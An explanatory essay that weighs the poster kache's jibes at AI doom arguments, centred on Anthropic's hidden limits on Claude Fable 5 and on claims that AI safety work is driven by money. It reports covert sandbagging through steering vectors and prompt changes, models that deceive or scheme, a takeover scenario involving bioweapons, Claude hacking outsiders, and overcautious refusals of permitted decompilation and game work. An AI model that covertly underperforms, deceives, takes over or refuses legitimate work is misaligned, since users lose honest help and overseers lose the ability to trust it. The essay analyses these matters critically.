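# kache (@yacineMTB) on AI doom arguments and the AI safety community

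## Who kache is and how to read his posts

kache is the display name of Yacine, a software engineer who posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @yacineMTB. He builds meme software and small robots. He also mocks the idea that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and the people who warn about it. Those people have written books, forecasts and technical papers. He answers mostly in posts of a sentence or two, many of them jokes. Before anyone can judge whether the posts contain good arguments, it helps to know what he does for a living, what he is mocking, and how much an offhand remark can show about what a person believes.

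### Work

He has worked as an engineer at Stripe, the payments company, and at X. His author line in an old newsletter, which Reletter's *scribepod* reproduces, describes him as "previously eng at stripe". He later got the job at X, where he worked on the site's code, through a side project called dingboard. He tells that story in a video interview on daily.dev, where he recommends building in public and experimenting often.

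dingboard is a tool for making memes. He wrote it because a diagramming program he had been using put a watermark on his pictures, according to TBPN Digest's *Dingboard founder Yacine left X to focus on his meme-making app* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave a technology talk show that June. Subscribers paid $12.99 a month, and at its peak the app brought in about $10,000 a month. He dismissed the idea of a $15 million investment round as lame. Other programmers know the tool as his: the developer of an image editor listed in ecosyste.ms' *dex-vision* names dingboard, "from yacine", as the motivation.

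By the time of that interview he had left X. He used to read every change engineers pushed to the company's codebase, but after X merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the changes came too fast for him to keep up. He worked remotely, declined when his manager asked him to come in, and lost the job shortly afterwards. TBPN Digest describes him as bullish about the merged company and willing to return to a large technology firm for $2.5 million, with the AI developer Cohere among the firms he would consider.

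His next project was the Dingbot, a disposable lawn robot made of 3D-printed parts, cheap components and an ESP32, a small computer chip that hobbyists use to control devices. Customers would pay $25 a month, and he would replace the robots when they broke. He also wanted to train robots for single jobs, such as pulling up dandelions, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. He ruled out humanoid robots. All this was still a plan in June 2025.

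The software he did finish includes two early experiments with language models. On 31 December 2022, he announced a script that collected a week of links to new AI papers from another X account, downloaded the papers, extracted their introductions and conclusions, had GPT turn them into a dialogue, and produced a podcast. Marginal Revolution's *New entry into the podcast space* (2022) reproduces the announcement. The code survives in *Scribepod*, a copy by the GitHub user an1310, which includes a sample conversation about the history of the burrito between two invented hosts, Alice and Bob. The other experiment, which SourcePulse's *talk by yacineMTB* describes, let a user hold a spoken conversation with a language model running entirely on the user's own machine. It linked a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, and 592 GitHub users had starred it.

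By 2025 he was writing code with his own setup, which sent requests to models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. He has several years of daily experience with what these systems do well and badly. He can therefore speak with some authority about depending on a commercial model for work, which is relevant to his June 2026 posts on Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He has much less authority on whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves, since nobody has experience of that and his known projects do not include research on it.

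### Audience

In June 2026 kache had about 297,000 followers, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Following an account doesn't imply agreement, but it does mean that kache's jokes about AI safety can reach people who decide how AI companies handle it.

Clark's reading shows that the two worlds are close enough for a person to follow kache and still take the people he mocks seriously. In *Import AI 421*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark reported on a paper about the technical means of slowing or stopping AI progress. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders were about to publish a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clark remarked drily that readers should be able to tell MIRI's outlook from the book's title, then discussed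 the paper anyway.

Ridicule matters in a field like this because most people cannot check a forecast about future machines, so they look at how others react to it. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking, at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, why activists worried about extinction and activists opposed to data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Nobody had refuted the worry about extinction, but anyone in the room who privately shared it had learned that they could be laughed at for saying so. That audience had come to hear a left-wing critic of the industry, whereas kache jokes as an engineer who likes the technology, and his jokes may work in the same way on other engineers. That is a reason to examine them, though no one appears to have measured whether they have changed anyone's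 mind.

### The ideas he mocks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a tyranny that no one could overthrow. A doom argument is an argument that advanced AI is likely to cause such a catastrophe. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who accepts such an argument.

Doom arguments vary, but most have roughly this shape:

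1. AI systems will come to exceed humans in capability, meaning what they can do, whatever they are aimed at.
2. Developers will not have solved alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend.
3. A very capable system with unintended aims will seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any aim.
4. People will fail to stop it.

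Someone can doubt any of these steps, and the doubts compound. A person who gives each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. Because the argument needs every step, a critic can defeat it by refuting just one. But the critic has to say which one, and it is usually unclear from a joke.

Forecasters have recently put dates on the first step. In November 2026, according to Wennerberg, the AI Futures Project predicted that an AI able to do the work of an AI company's researchers would arrive in 2027 if development continues on its current path. Such a system could then help build its own successors, with each generation speeding up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the group's most lurid scenario, an AI secretly infects most of humanity with biological weapons and then triggers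 them.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, estimated a maybe 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The two figures are not comparable because Shlegeris includes wars and disasters that most people would survive, while Hubinger counts only extinction.

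Wennerberg discusses both men under the heading of "prophets of doom", though neither says that catastrophe is more likely than not. People often use such labels this loosely, which makes mockery hard to answer. A doomer in the strict sense thinks disaster is the probable outcome. Someone at 10% thinks it probably won't happen, but that a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is still intolerable. An objection that works against the strict doomer, such as "you can't be that sure", may not work against someone at 10%.

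Many doom arguments originated in the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong, an internet forum devoted to clear reasoning. Effective altruism, or EA, is a separate movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Some of them concluded that reducing existential risk was the best use of both, and EA donors became major funders of AI safety research. The two groups share many members, some of whom went to work at AI companies. But plenty of effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals, and a person can accept a doom argument without belonging to either group. A jibe at "EAs" or "rationalists" is therefore aimed at a social circle and may not address any doom argument.

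Writers disagree about how far these ideas have spread beyond that circle. Wennerberg thinks very few outsiders take them seriously. But two months earlier, Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, reported a week of questions about extinction from people who rarely talk about AI. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that nearly everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance of their systems killing everybody by the end of the decade. Merchant flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity, so he had no motive to exaggerate the alarm. Both reports are anecdotes. kache's posts on Anthropic predate the episode by about three months.

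### Jokes, jibes and arguments

Digg, a site that reproduces posts from X, automatically sorted 200 of kache's posts. It labelled 26.1% humorous, 18.1% provocative and 3.4% combative. It does not list AI risk among his topics.

Judging by these figures, he jokes a lot, seldom picks outright fights, and treats AI doom as a sideline. The figures are less exact than their decimals make them look. No whole number of posts out of 200 comes to 26.1%, since 52 posts would be 26.0% and 53 would be 26.5%, so Digg must have counted something other than one label per post or used a sample of slightly different size. Software that labels tone also has particular trouble with deadpan, because a joke and a sincere statement can use identical words.

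The absence of AI risk from the list of topics proves even less, because such lists normally leave out rare topics. Even if Digg had drawn the sample at random and it contained no posts on AI risk, such posts could still plausibly make up as much as 1.5% of his total. This estimate uses the statistical rule of thumb that an event that does not occur in *n* trials could plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. For someone who posts ten times a day, 1.5% is about 55 posts a year.

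The overall shares also don't show how he writes about AI safety in particular. All of the combative posts could have been aimed at doomers without changing Digg's percentages. The sorting gives readers good reason to suspect a joke before they open a post, but they can't tell from it whether a particular post is a joke, or whether he means what it says.

His views on AI doom have to be read from his posts, and little of the record is easy to find outside X. The only easily found post from before 2026 is the December 2022 podcast announcement, which has nothing to do with risk. His newsletter ran to two issues, both about the podcast. The published summaries of his interviews cover jobs, tools and robots, and none of them quotes his subscriber-only blog. He may well have argued about AI doom at length between 2023 and 2025, in posts that only a search of X itself would find, so the gap isn't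 evidence that he had no views then. The available posts show what he was willing to say on the dates he wrote them, but the gap makes it impossible to say with confidence how his views developed.

How much a post shows about kache's views depends on the kind of post. If he makes a claim and gives a reason for it, the argument counts fully as his view. Readers can set it out as premises and test them, as long as they mark anything they had to add to complete the reasoning.

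A jibe at a person or group is good evidence of what he thinks of them but poor evidence about AI. Some jibes contain a factual claim that readers can check, such as that safety researchers do the work for the money. If that were true, the four steps above would be no more or less correct, but the researchers would have a motive to exaggerate, which is a fair reason to trust them less. This matters because most people who take the 10% and 20% figures seriously are trusting the researchers and have not worked through the reasoning themselves.

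Jokes are the hardest case. A joke can depend on a belief without stating it, so a sensible test is to ask what he would have to believe for the joke to work. For example, in his instructions for the podcast code, he wrote that users could expect "Not a lot" of maintenance because he was very busy procrastinating on Twitter. The joke works only if he really does not plan to maintain the code, and a user would be right to rely on that. Often the test gives no clear answer. A joke about alignment might come from someone who thinks the problem is imaginary, someone who thinks it is real but the researchers are hopeless, or someone who simply liked the line. In that case, the joke shows that he finds the subject funny, but it is not enough to attribute a particular belief to him.

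According to TBPN's notes on an interview with him, kache described his posting in terms of honesty and a balance between fun and stress. The notes paraphrase him loosely and call him a co-host of the show, apparently by mistake. Even if they are accurate, someone committed to honesty can still tease a great deal, so it remains difficult to tell when he is serious. But his description does give some grounds for taking him at his word when he stops joking and gives a reason.

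## Are hidden limits on AI models a danger in themselves?

On 11 June 2026, kache wrote that secretly using AI models to change human thought was a dangerous precedent and showed that the people responsible were extremists. He was criticizing Anthropic, which two days earlier had released Claude Fable 5, a model with some limits that users could not see. The post counts as his view because he opened it with "Jokes aside" and gave a reason.

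### What Anthropic did

Fable 5 shares its underlying network with Mythos 5, a model Anthropic gave only to vetted partners because of its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 so it could offer the model to the public, and most of them were visible. If Anthropic's software flagged a request about hacking or dangerous biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice.

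Anthropic treated requests for help with building the most advanced language models differently. It used hidden safeguards, which are limits on a model's help that the user isn't told about at the time. It disclosed them in one passage of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and precautions. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage in its *System Card* (2026), but an AI safety researcher had already copied the original into a post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026). According to the original passage, the safeguards covered work such as building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), spreading training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

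The passage named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of a model, or a small add-on to it, which takes less computing than retraining the whole model. All three interfere with how the model arrives at an answer. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

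The company cited safety. It feared speeding up other developers who might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but such a ban does little to stop the developers most willing to break it.

Researchers found the passage within hours of the release, and on 10 June Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The restriction stayed in place, but flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programmers connecting their own software to the model would get a refusal with a reason.

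kache therefore posted a day after Anthropic had promised to stop hiding the limits. That doesn't defeat his argument, which depends on what the company had been willing to do. It does mean that the apology and the reversal are part of the evidence about what sort of people run it.

### Is weaker help a way of steering thought?

Filled out with the steps that a short post leaves unstated, the argument runs as follows:

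1. AI models shape what people think and make.
2. Weakening a model's help without telling the user steers what that user thinks and makes.
3. A developer willing to do this will go further.
4. So the willingness shows that the people in charge are extremists.

The charge of secretly changing thought, the warning about precedent and the conclusion are kache's. The connecting steps are a reconstruction.

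The first premise is easy to accept. One researcher writes in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* that nearly everyone who does technical work on AI safety relies heavily on AI coding agents, and kache writes code with models from several companies.

The second is harder, because making someone less effective is different from making them believe something. Anthropic was trying to slow rival developers down, not change their politics or their opinion of Anthropic. But poor help can still produce false beliefs if the user takes it for the model's best effort. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to test a new way of dividing training among 1,000 chips, and the weakened model writes code that runs slowly. The engineer may decide that the idea is bad and drop it. With a notice that the model's help was limited, the engineer would know to try another model or do the work by hand.

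So the premise holds for a narrow set of beliefs about engineering, and "human thought" is too broad a term for them. The indirect effects were probably wider. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, argued that the small share of affected requests understated the problem. He wrote that having people worry about sabotage in 3% of their requests is far worse than openly switching them to a weaker model in 0.3%. Anyone working near the forbidden area would have had a reason to distrust a bad answer, but no way to check whether that distrust was justified.

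Mowshowitz also made the best counterargument, which is that every AI company inhibits some of its models' outputs in ways users can't see, for example to keep them from being sexual or violent. If all invisible shaping is sinister, then so is the shaping of every commercial model, including those kache uses. Still, training that applies to everyone differs from a limit that switches on only for selected requests. Users can discover the effects of such training by comparing notes, but they may find no pattern in a selective limit, since most of them get the full model and the others don't know that they haven't.

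That difference is why the methods matter more than this use of them. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, describes other ways a developer could use the same methods. The developer could make a model trained to be honest less honest whenever software detected a sensitive question. It could also make a model trained to be impartial favour a company or a government, but only for members of one political party, or for one person. These would be clear cases of secretly steering thought. Anthropic did none of these things, but it showed that it had built most of what they would require.

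### Does publishing the policy answer the charge of secrecy?

Anthropic announced the policy on the day it took effect, so the policy's existence was not secret. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. A company that meant to manipulate its users could have left the policy unannounced, and outsiders might never have known.

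But Anthropic disclosed only that the policy existed, not when it was applied to a particular request. If a pharmacist puts up a sign saying that suspicious customers will get weaker pills, his customers know the policy but still can't tell which pills they were given. Anthropic's disclosure was also hard to find. In the launch announcement, it listed the three visible kinds of safeguard and promised to inform users whenever those applied, but didn't mention the fourth kind. A customer who read only the announcement would have wrongly believed that users were told whenever any safeguard applied.

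Anthropic had also set a higher standard in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave. It asks Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Forethought concluded that the hidden safeguards plausibly ran against this commitment, because Anthropic was making its system do what it had trained the model not to do. kache was therefore largely right about the secrecy.

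In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic's developer account on X explained why the company had chosen a hidden safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard doesn't show people whether they have triggered it, so it can target fewer requests, with fewer mistakes, and Anthropic could release the model sooner.

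This is a sensible engineering reason, and the safety researcher on LessWrong had guessed much of it before Anthropic explained itself. But the researcher also questioned why, if hiding a safeguard makes it harder to beat, Anthropic used visible ones against biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a failure could be far worse. Anthropic may have had more time to prepare those. Its own account suggests that haste played a large part, which is a less flattering explanation than safety but a much more ordinary one than extremism.

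### Does one measure predict the next?

kache's third premise is a forecast, and the later record is mixed. Anthropic withdrew the concealment within two days. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A company on a steady march towards tighter control would hardly do that. On the other hand, the biology blocks were visible, so users could complain about them, and the June reversal followed a public outcry. Both episodes show that Anthropic responds to pressure. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do if nobody knew.

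Invented numbers can illustrate how much one incident should change an observer's estimate of the risk. Suppose the observer had thought there was a 5% chance that Anthropic would one day secretly steer its users' opinions, and that a company that would do this is three times as likely as one that wouldn't to adopt a policy like this one. Learning of the policy should raise the 5% to about 14%. If such a company is also half as likely to publish the policy and then abandon it within two days, the estimate should fall back to about 7%. Other inputs would give other answers, but only very lopsided ones would make this incident grounds for confidence that worse will follow.

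The word "precedent" can also be read without any claim about Anthropic's character. Once one company has built and used the tools, others may copy it, and governments may ask for the same. Forethought points out that governments have already pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. This version of the premise is more convincing, but Anthropic may not have been first. TechInformed reported that Google had earlier described real-time defences meant to degrade any "student" model that a rival trains on Gemini's answers.

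The conclusion about extremists is the weakest step. If extremists are people who will do extreme things for a cause, then an observer needs some sign that a cause drove the decision and that the people behind it would not back down. Protecting a lead over competitors is normal business, and the company said that a ban on using a model to build its rivals is standard across the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that critics suspected the company of protecting its lead. In a 20 June post about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kache raises the separate question of whether money explains AI safety more generally.

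Anthropic's second justification didn't help it. After the outcry, a spokesperson spoke of national security and of keeping foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in chips and the software that runs on them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). That could justify refusing a Chinese chip designer, but it does little to explain weakening the answers given to an American academic. A company that gives safety, contract terms and national security as reasons for one rule, all of which suit its commercial interests, invites suspicion of self-interest rather than zealotry, because zealots are not usually so flexible about their reasons.

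### The danger of concentrated control

Many people shared kache's alarm, including xlr8harder, a pseudonymous commentator on X. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development called effective accelerationism, complained about what the policy meant for researchers outside Anthropic. He had a stake in it because his company, Extropic, designs AI chips, and chip design was on Anthropic's list. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, wrote that the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that it would affect few users but worried about those few, who help people elsewhere to understand and use AI.

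Objections also came from people who take AI risk seriously. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, and he gave the quick reversal an A+, but he called the concealment a serious mistake that the company should have foreseen. The safety researcher on LessWrong wrote of a "pretty dangerous precedent" a day before kache's post. That researcher and several friends hesitated to use the model at all because they couldn't tell whether their own safety work would trigger the limits. A person can therefore fully agree with kache's complaint about secrecy and still accept a doom argument.

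The complaint is an argument about AI risk. It assumes that people will depend on AI models for much of their thinking and work, that a few companies will control those models, and that this control is dangerous because the companies can abuse it unseen. In the usual doom argument, developers fail at alignment and the AI pursues its own aims, whereas here the AI does what its developer intends, at the user's expense. Better alignment techniques would make this danger worse if they served only the developer. In the extreme, such control could lead to a tyranny that no one could overthrow, which counts as an existential catastrophe. The complaint doesn't commit kache to that conclusion, but it is inconsistent with treating all fear of powerful AI as a joke.

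Kache and Anthropic disagree about who should have the technology. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that the company was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would widen its lead. He proposed that the leading lab instead stop using its top model for such work and let others use it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stand still, but the lab in second place could use the model to overtake the first. His rule would spread power more evenly, but it would not reliably slow AI development.

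The stakes depend on how useful Fable 5 was for AI research. Anthropic reported that the underlying model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. If the model helped only a little, outside researchers lost little and the restriction added little safety. The more it helped, the stronger their grievance, but also the stronger Anthropic's case for worrying about who else used it. Critics who call the loss enormous are conceding that AI can already speed up AI development, a process that many doom arguments rely on.

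The US government also restricted access to Fable 5. On 12 June, the day after kache's post, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to cut off the model for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic suspended it for everyone. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model returned on 1 July with a new safeguard against the workaround that had prompted the order. The suspension was far more drastic than the hidden limits, but everybody could see it and argue about it.

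Forethought's proposed remedies would address kache's worry without anyone having to decide who is an extremist. AI companies could pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that switch on for particular users or requests. They could also apply their published standards of behaviour to the whole system a customer uses, including software wrapped around the model. Employees who blew the whistle on a breach could then point to a clear promise. For now, such a pledge would offer only weak protection because outsiders have no good way to check it. Forethought wants independent verification to follow.

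## Is AI safety a pursuit of money and status?

On 20 June 2026, kache posted a jibe at Dario Amodei that strung together job automation, models that trick users and a demand for billions. The joke depends on a contrast: a man warns that his product will do harm, then wants a fortune to make more of it. Turned into an argument, it would run as follows:

1. Amodei warns that AI will take people's jobs and that models deceive people.
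2. He also seeks billions of dollars to build more capable models.
3. Nobody who believed the warnings would do that.
4. So he doesn't believe them.

The third premise and the conclusion are a reconstruction, and the joke works without them, because it is just as funny if Amodei believes every word and carries on anyway.

### What Amodei said

The post quoted a headline in which Amodei warned of "existential risk", meaning the risk that AI companies would go bankrupt. Brave New Coin's *Anthropic AI CEO Dario Amodei Warns $1 Trillion Compute Era Could Push* credits the X account First Squawk with a similar line, that AI firms must earn hundreds of billions or face "existential financial pressure".

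The closest match among Amodei's own remarks is from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Patel asked why Amodei wasn't buying every computer he could get if he expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years. Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually, which would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to place orders before knowing whether that growth would continue. If he committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue grew only fivefold a year, Anthropic would bring in $250 billion and be unable to pay. "If you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves," he said, meaning the company.

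He concluded that a firm should plan to support hundreds of billions, not trillions. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported this at the time as a case for restraint. By late June, Vaswani (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Firms Need “Hundreds of Billions” in Revenue*, instead presented the same figure as what a company might need to earn to survive.

Still, kache's post was broadly accurate. Three days before it, Bloomberg published an interview with Amodei, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), in which Emily Chang asked why a company valued at nearly a trillion dollars needed so much money. Amodei called fundraising a buffer against uncertainty about future revenue. Chang also asked about his warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He said he was still about as worried,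 but complained that people cut his warnings down to three seconds and left out his proposed remedies, such as a tax on AI use. The post's remark about tricking users could refer to tests in which models deceive people, or to the limits that Anthropic had hidden in Fable 5 earlier that month.

The warning about jobs also appeals to investors. Patel put the world's wages at around $50 trillion a year, so AI companies that captured 1% of that would take in $500 billion a year. This appeal gives Amodei a motive to issue the warning whether or not he believes it. It does much less to explain warnings about AI deception, because few customers want a product that lies to them.

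### The software Claude used to refuse

In October 2026, kache posted that Claude now decompiles software it used to lecture him about. Decompiling means turning a finished program back into code a person can read and change. Programmers do it to repair old software and find security flaws, but also to copy other people's work.

One user's experience can't show why the model changed. His fits a cynical account of AI safety, in which a company moralises until its rivals offer customers the same thing without moralising. But Anthropic may have decided that the old refusals were mistaken, or a more capable model may be better at telling a repair from a theft.

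Later events complicate the idea that competition simply wears down scruples. Around 27 October, Anthropic gave its coding tool a rule against recreating specific existing games, with no setting to turn it off, according to a YouTuber quoted by Parreno (2026) in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reported that the restrictions also affected legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting. Anthropic then partly relented, and Claude began offering to build an original game in the requested genre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*. By 10 November, Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, was describing a crackdown across AI companies, which he expected to push hobbyists towards models they could run themselves.

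So the rules loosened, tightened and loosened again within weeks. Parreno suggests that fear of lawsuits motivated the ban, which explains the tightening better than safety or competition does. The episode is good evidence that a refusal phrased as a moral objection may have a commercial or legal reason. Nobody had claimed that decompiling a video game could cause extinction, so the episode has little bearing on that risk.

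### Insincere, biased or wrong?

No easily found post by kache discusses EA funding, AI safety salaries or status among rationalists. Others question the motives behind AI warnings more broadly. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" must have "ulterior reasons", according to a Fortune headline. Such an accusation can mean that people in AI safety don't believe their own warnings, that money and status have biased their judgment, or that the warnings are false. Critics often switch between these claims, though each needs its own evidence.

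To show insincerity, a critic needs signs of what people believe in private, such as internal messages that contradict their speeches, or decisions that make no sense if the speeches are honest. Biased people can be honest, so a critic alleging bias would instead look for mistakes that consistently favor their financial interests, or for people who draw different conclusions from the same evidence depending on who employs them. Showing that the warnings are false requires evidence about AI, for instance that developers can reliably control very capable systems.

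The warnings could be correct even if the first two accusations are both true. Suppose a man who sells smoke alarms tells a homeowner that her wiring is dangerous. His commission gives her a good reason to have an electrician check, but it isn't evidence that the wiring is safe.

The salesman's motive should affect how much his warning changes her estimate. Suppose she had thought there was a 5% chance of a dangerous fault. A warning from an inspector who catches 80% of such faults and wrongly condemns 20% of sound houses should raise her estimate to about 17%. A warning from a salesman who warns 90% of people with faults and 60% of people without should raise it only to about 7%. Even if he is completely dishonest and gives everyone the same speech, her estimate should stay at 5%. She would need some evidence that the wiring is safe to lower it further.

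A reader who distrusts every safety researcher should likewise return to whatever estimate seemed reasonable before hearing from them, and no lower.

### Do they believe it?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* compares AI companies with tobacco companies, whose own research linked smoking to cancer while they publicly cast doubt on the link. AI companies publicly warn of the danger and then present their own product as the responsible version. If these warnings are insincere, AI executives are doing the opposite of what tobacco companies did, telling everyone that their product might be catastrophic while privately thinking it is safe.

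Jacob Coxon's report that his colleagues at Anthropic feared catastrophe is hard to reconcile with this. When he resigned in September 2026, he also accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A former employee can know what colleagues say when no customers are listening. He might have exaggerated, since a dramatic resignation brings attention, but he had no obvious reason to flatter the people he was denouncing. His accusation is more serious than the charge that a company invents a danger to sell software, because a company that believes in the danger and builds AI anyway may be risking everybody's life. kache's joke fits Coxon's account at least as well as the cynical one.

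On 9 June, eleven days before kache's post, Finbarr Timbers, who writes about AI research, argued that Anthropic's warnings were sincere. Other people's honesty is hard to check, so it helps to look at what the company has given up.

In October, after the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic, Amodei listed costly measures the company had taken. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei cited the company's strict biology safeguards, its delay in releasing Mythos, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and its support for SB 53, a California AI law, at a time when regulation was unpopular. According to a summary published with the Bloomberg transcript, leaving China cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, which was then a significant share of its revenue. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures were costly, but thinks other considerations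 forced the company to take several of them.

Amodei conceded that a determined cynic could find an ulterior motive for each sacrifice. For example, a reputation for care is worth money to a company that sells mainly to other businesses, and he told Bloomberg that such customers care a lot about trust. But the cynic needs a separate explanation for every sacrifice, while a sincere belief in the danger explains most of them.

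The argument's third premise is that nobody who believed the warnings would build the technology. According to the same summary, Amodei puts the chance of civilisational collapse at 10–25% and thinks Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it. If he thought the chance was 20% without Anthropic and 18% with it, he would consider building the safer choice. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company that behaves responsibly puts pressure on the rest to do the same. The premise is therefore false as a general rule, but the case for building depends on whether his estimate of Anthropic's effect is accurate.

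### Does money bend their judgment?

That estimate is the one belief that lets a person fear AI and get rich from it. Anthropic's seven co-founders held about $200 billion between them, split almost evenly, according to an October 2026 headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* coverage page. That is nearly $29 billion each. Even honest people with so much at stake can find it easier to accept arguments for going ahead.

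Shaya Zarkesh, another commentator, takes roughly this view. He thinks the people at Anthropic are altruistic but prone to motivated reasoning, judging an argument partly by whether they like its conclusion. If he is right, that strengthens the charge of bias but weakens the charge of insincerity, because someone who was knowingly lying wouldn't need to persuade himself first.

Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, reaches a similar position from the business side. He sympathises with people who call Anthropic's warnings marketing, and he notes that the company released a version of Mythos to the public only two months after calling the model too dangerous for public release. But he thinks the caution may have been justified. In his view, Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, because a company that thinks the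 world is safer when it leads can treat almost any commercial advantage as a contribution to safety.

Calvin's criticisms include several possible examples of bias. Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing and was spending heavily to speed up its own AI research. It had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about the risks, even if others did not do the same. It had also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business, that the rules needed flexibility, and that the company could have handled the bill better. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the decisions mostly favor building faster with fewer outside constraints, as a critic would expect from bias.

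This bias can also lead AI companies to play down danger. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Commercial pressure can encourage a chief executive to talk about catastrophe in general while discouraging staff from publishing awkward findings about a product. Readers who assume that AI companies always overstate the risk will sometimes discount claims that already understate it.

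### A small world

Researchers at non-profits have no product to sell, but many depend on donors who already think AI is dangerous. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, the EA-linked funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A researcher who concluded that the danger was minor would be arguing for an end to such grants.

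The funders, researchers and company staff also know one another well. Amodei once shared a house with his sister Daniela, now a co-founder of Anthropic, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy in its early days. Transformer describes a field where people work together, live together and date each other, in a handful of buildings in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Its sources thought people generally handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith. Even so, friends who read the same forum can share a mistake for a long time before anyone else points it out.

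Peer review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but many safety researchers avoid it. Even a fast conference takes about three months, a long time in AI, and many researchers publish on LessWrong instead. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they skipped academic journals and conferences, some said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them. This is efficient, but it excludes the readers most likely to object. One group of critics compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with ape language studies from 50 years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what they saw. The critics take scheming seriously and want stricter research on it.

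However, money and status are a poor explanation for how the field began. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI about 25 years ago, and for much of the time since then most academics regarded its concerns as very fringe. Money and status explain more about recent recruits. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. The boom in jobs can't have produced the main doom arguments, which are older, but it may affect who repeats them and how critically.

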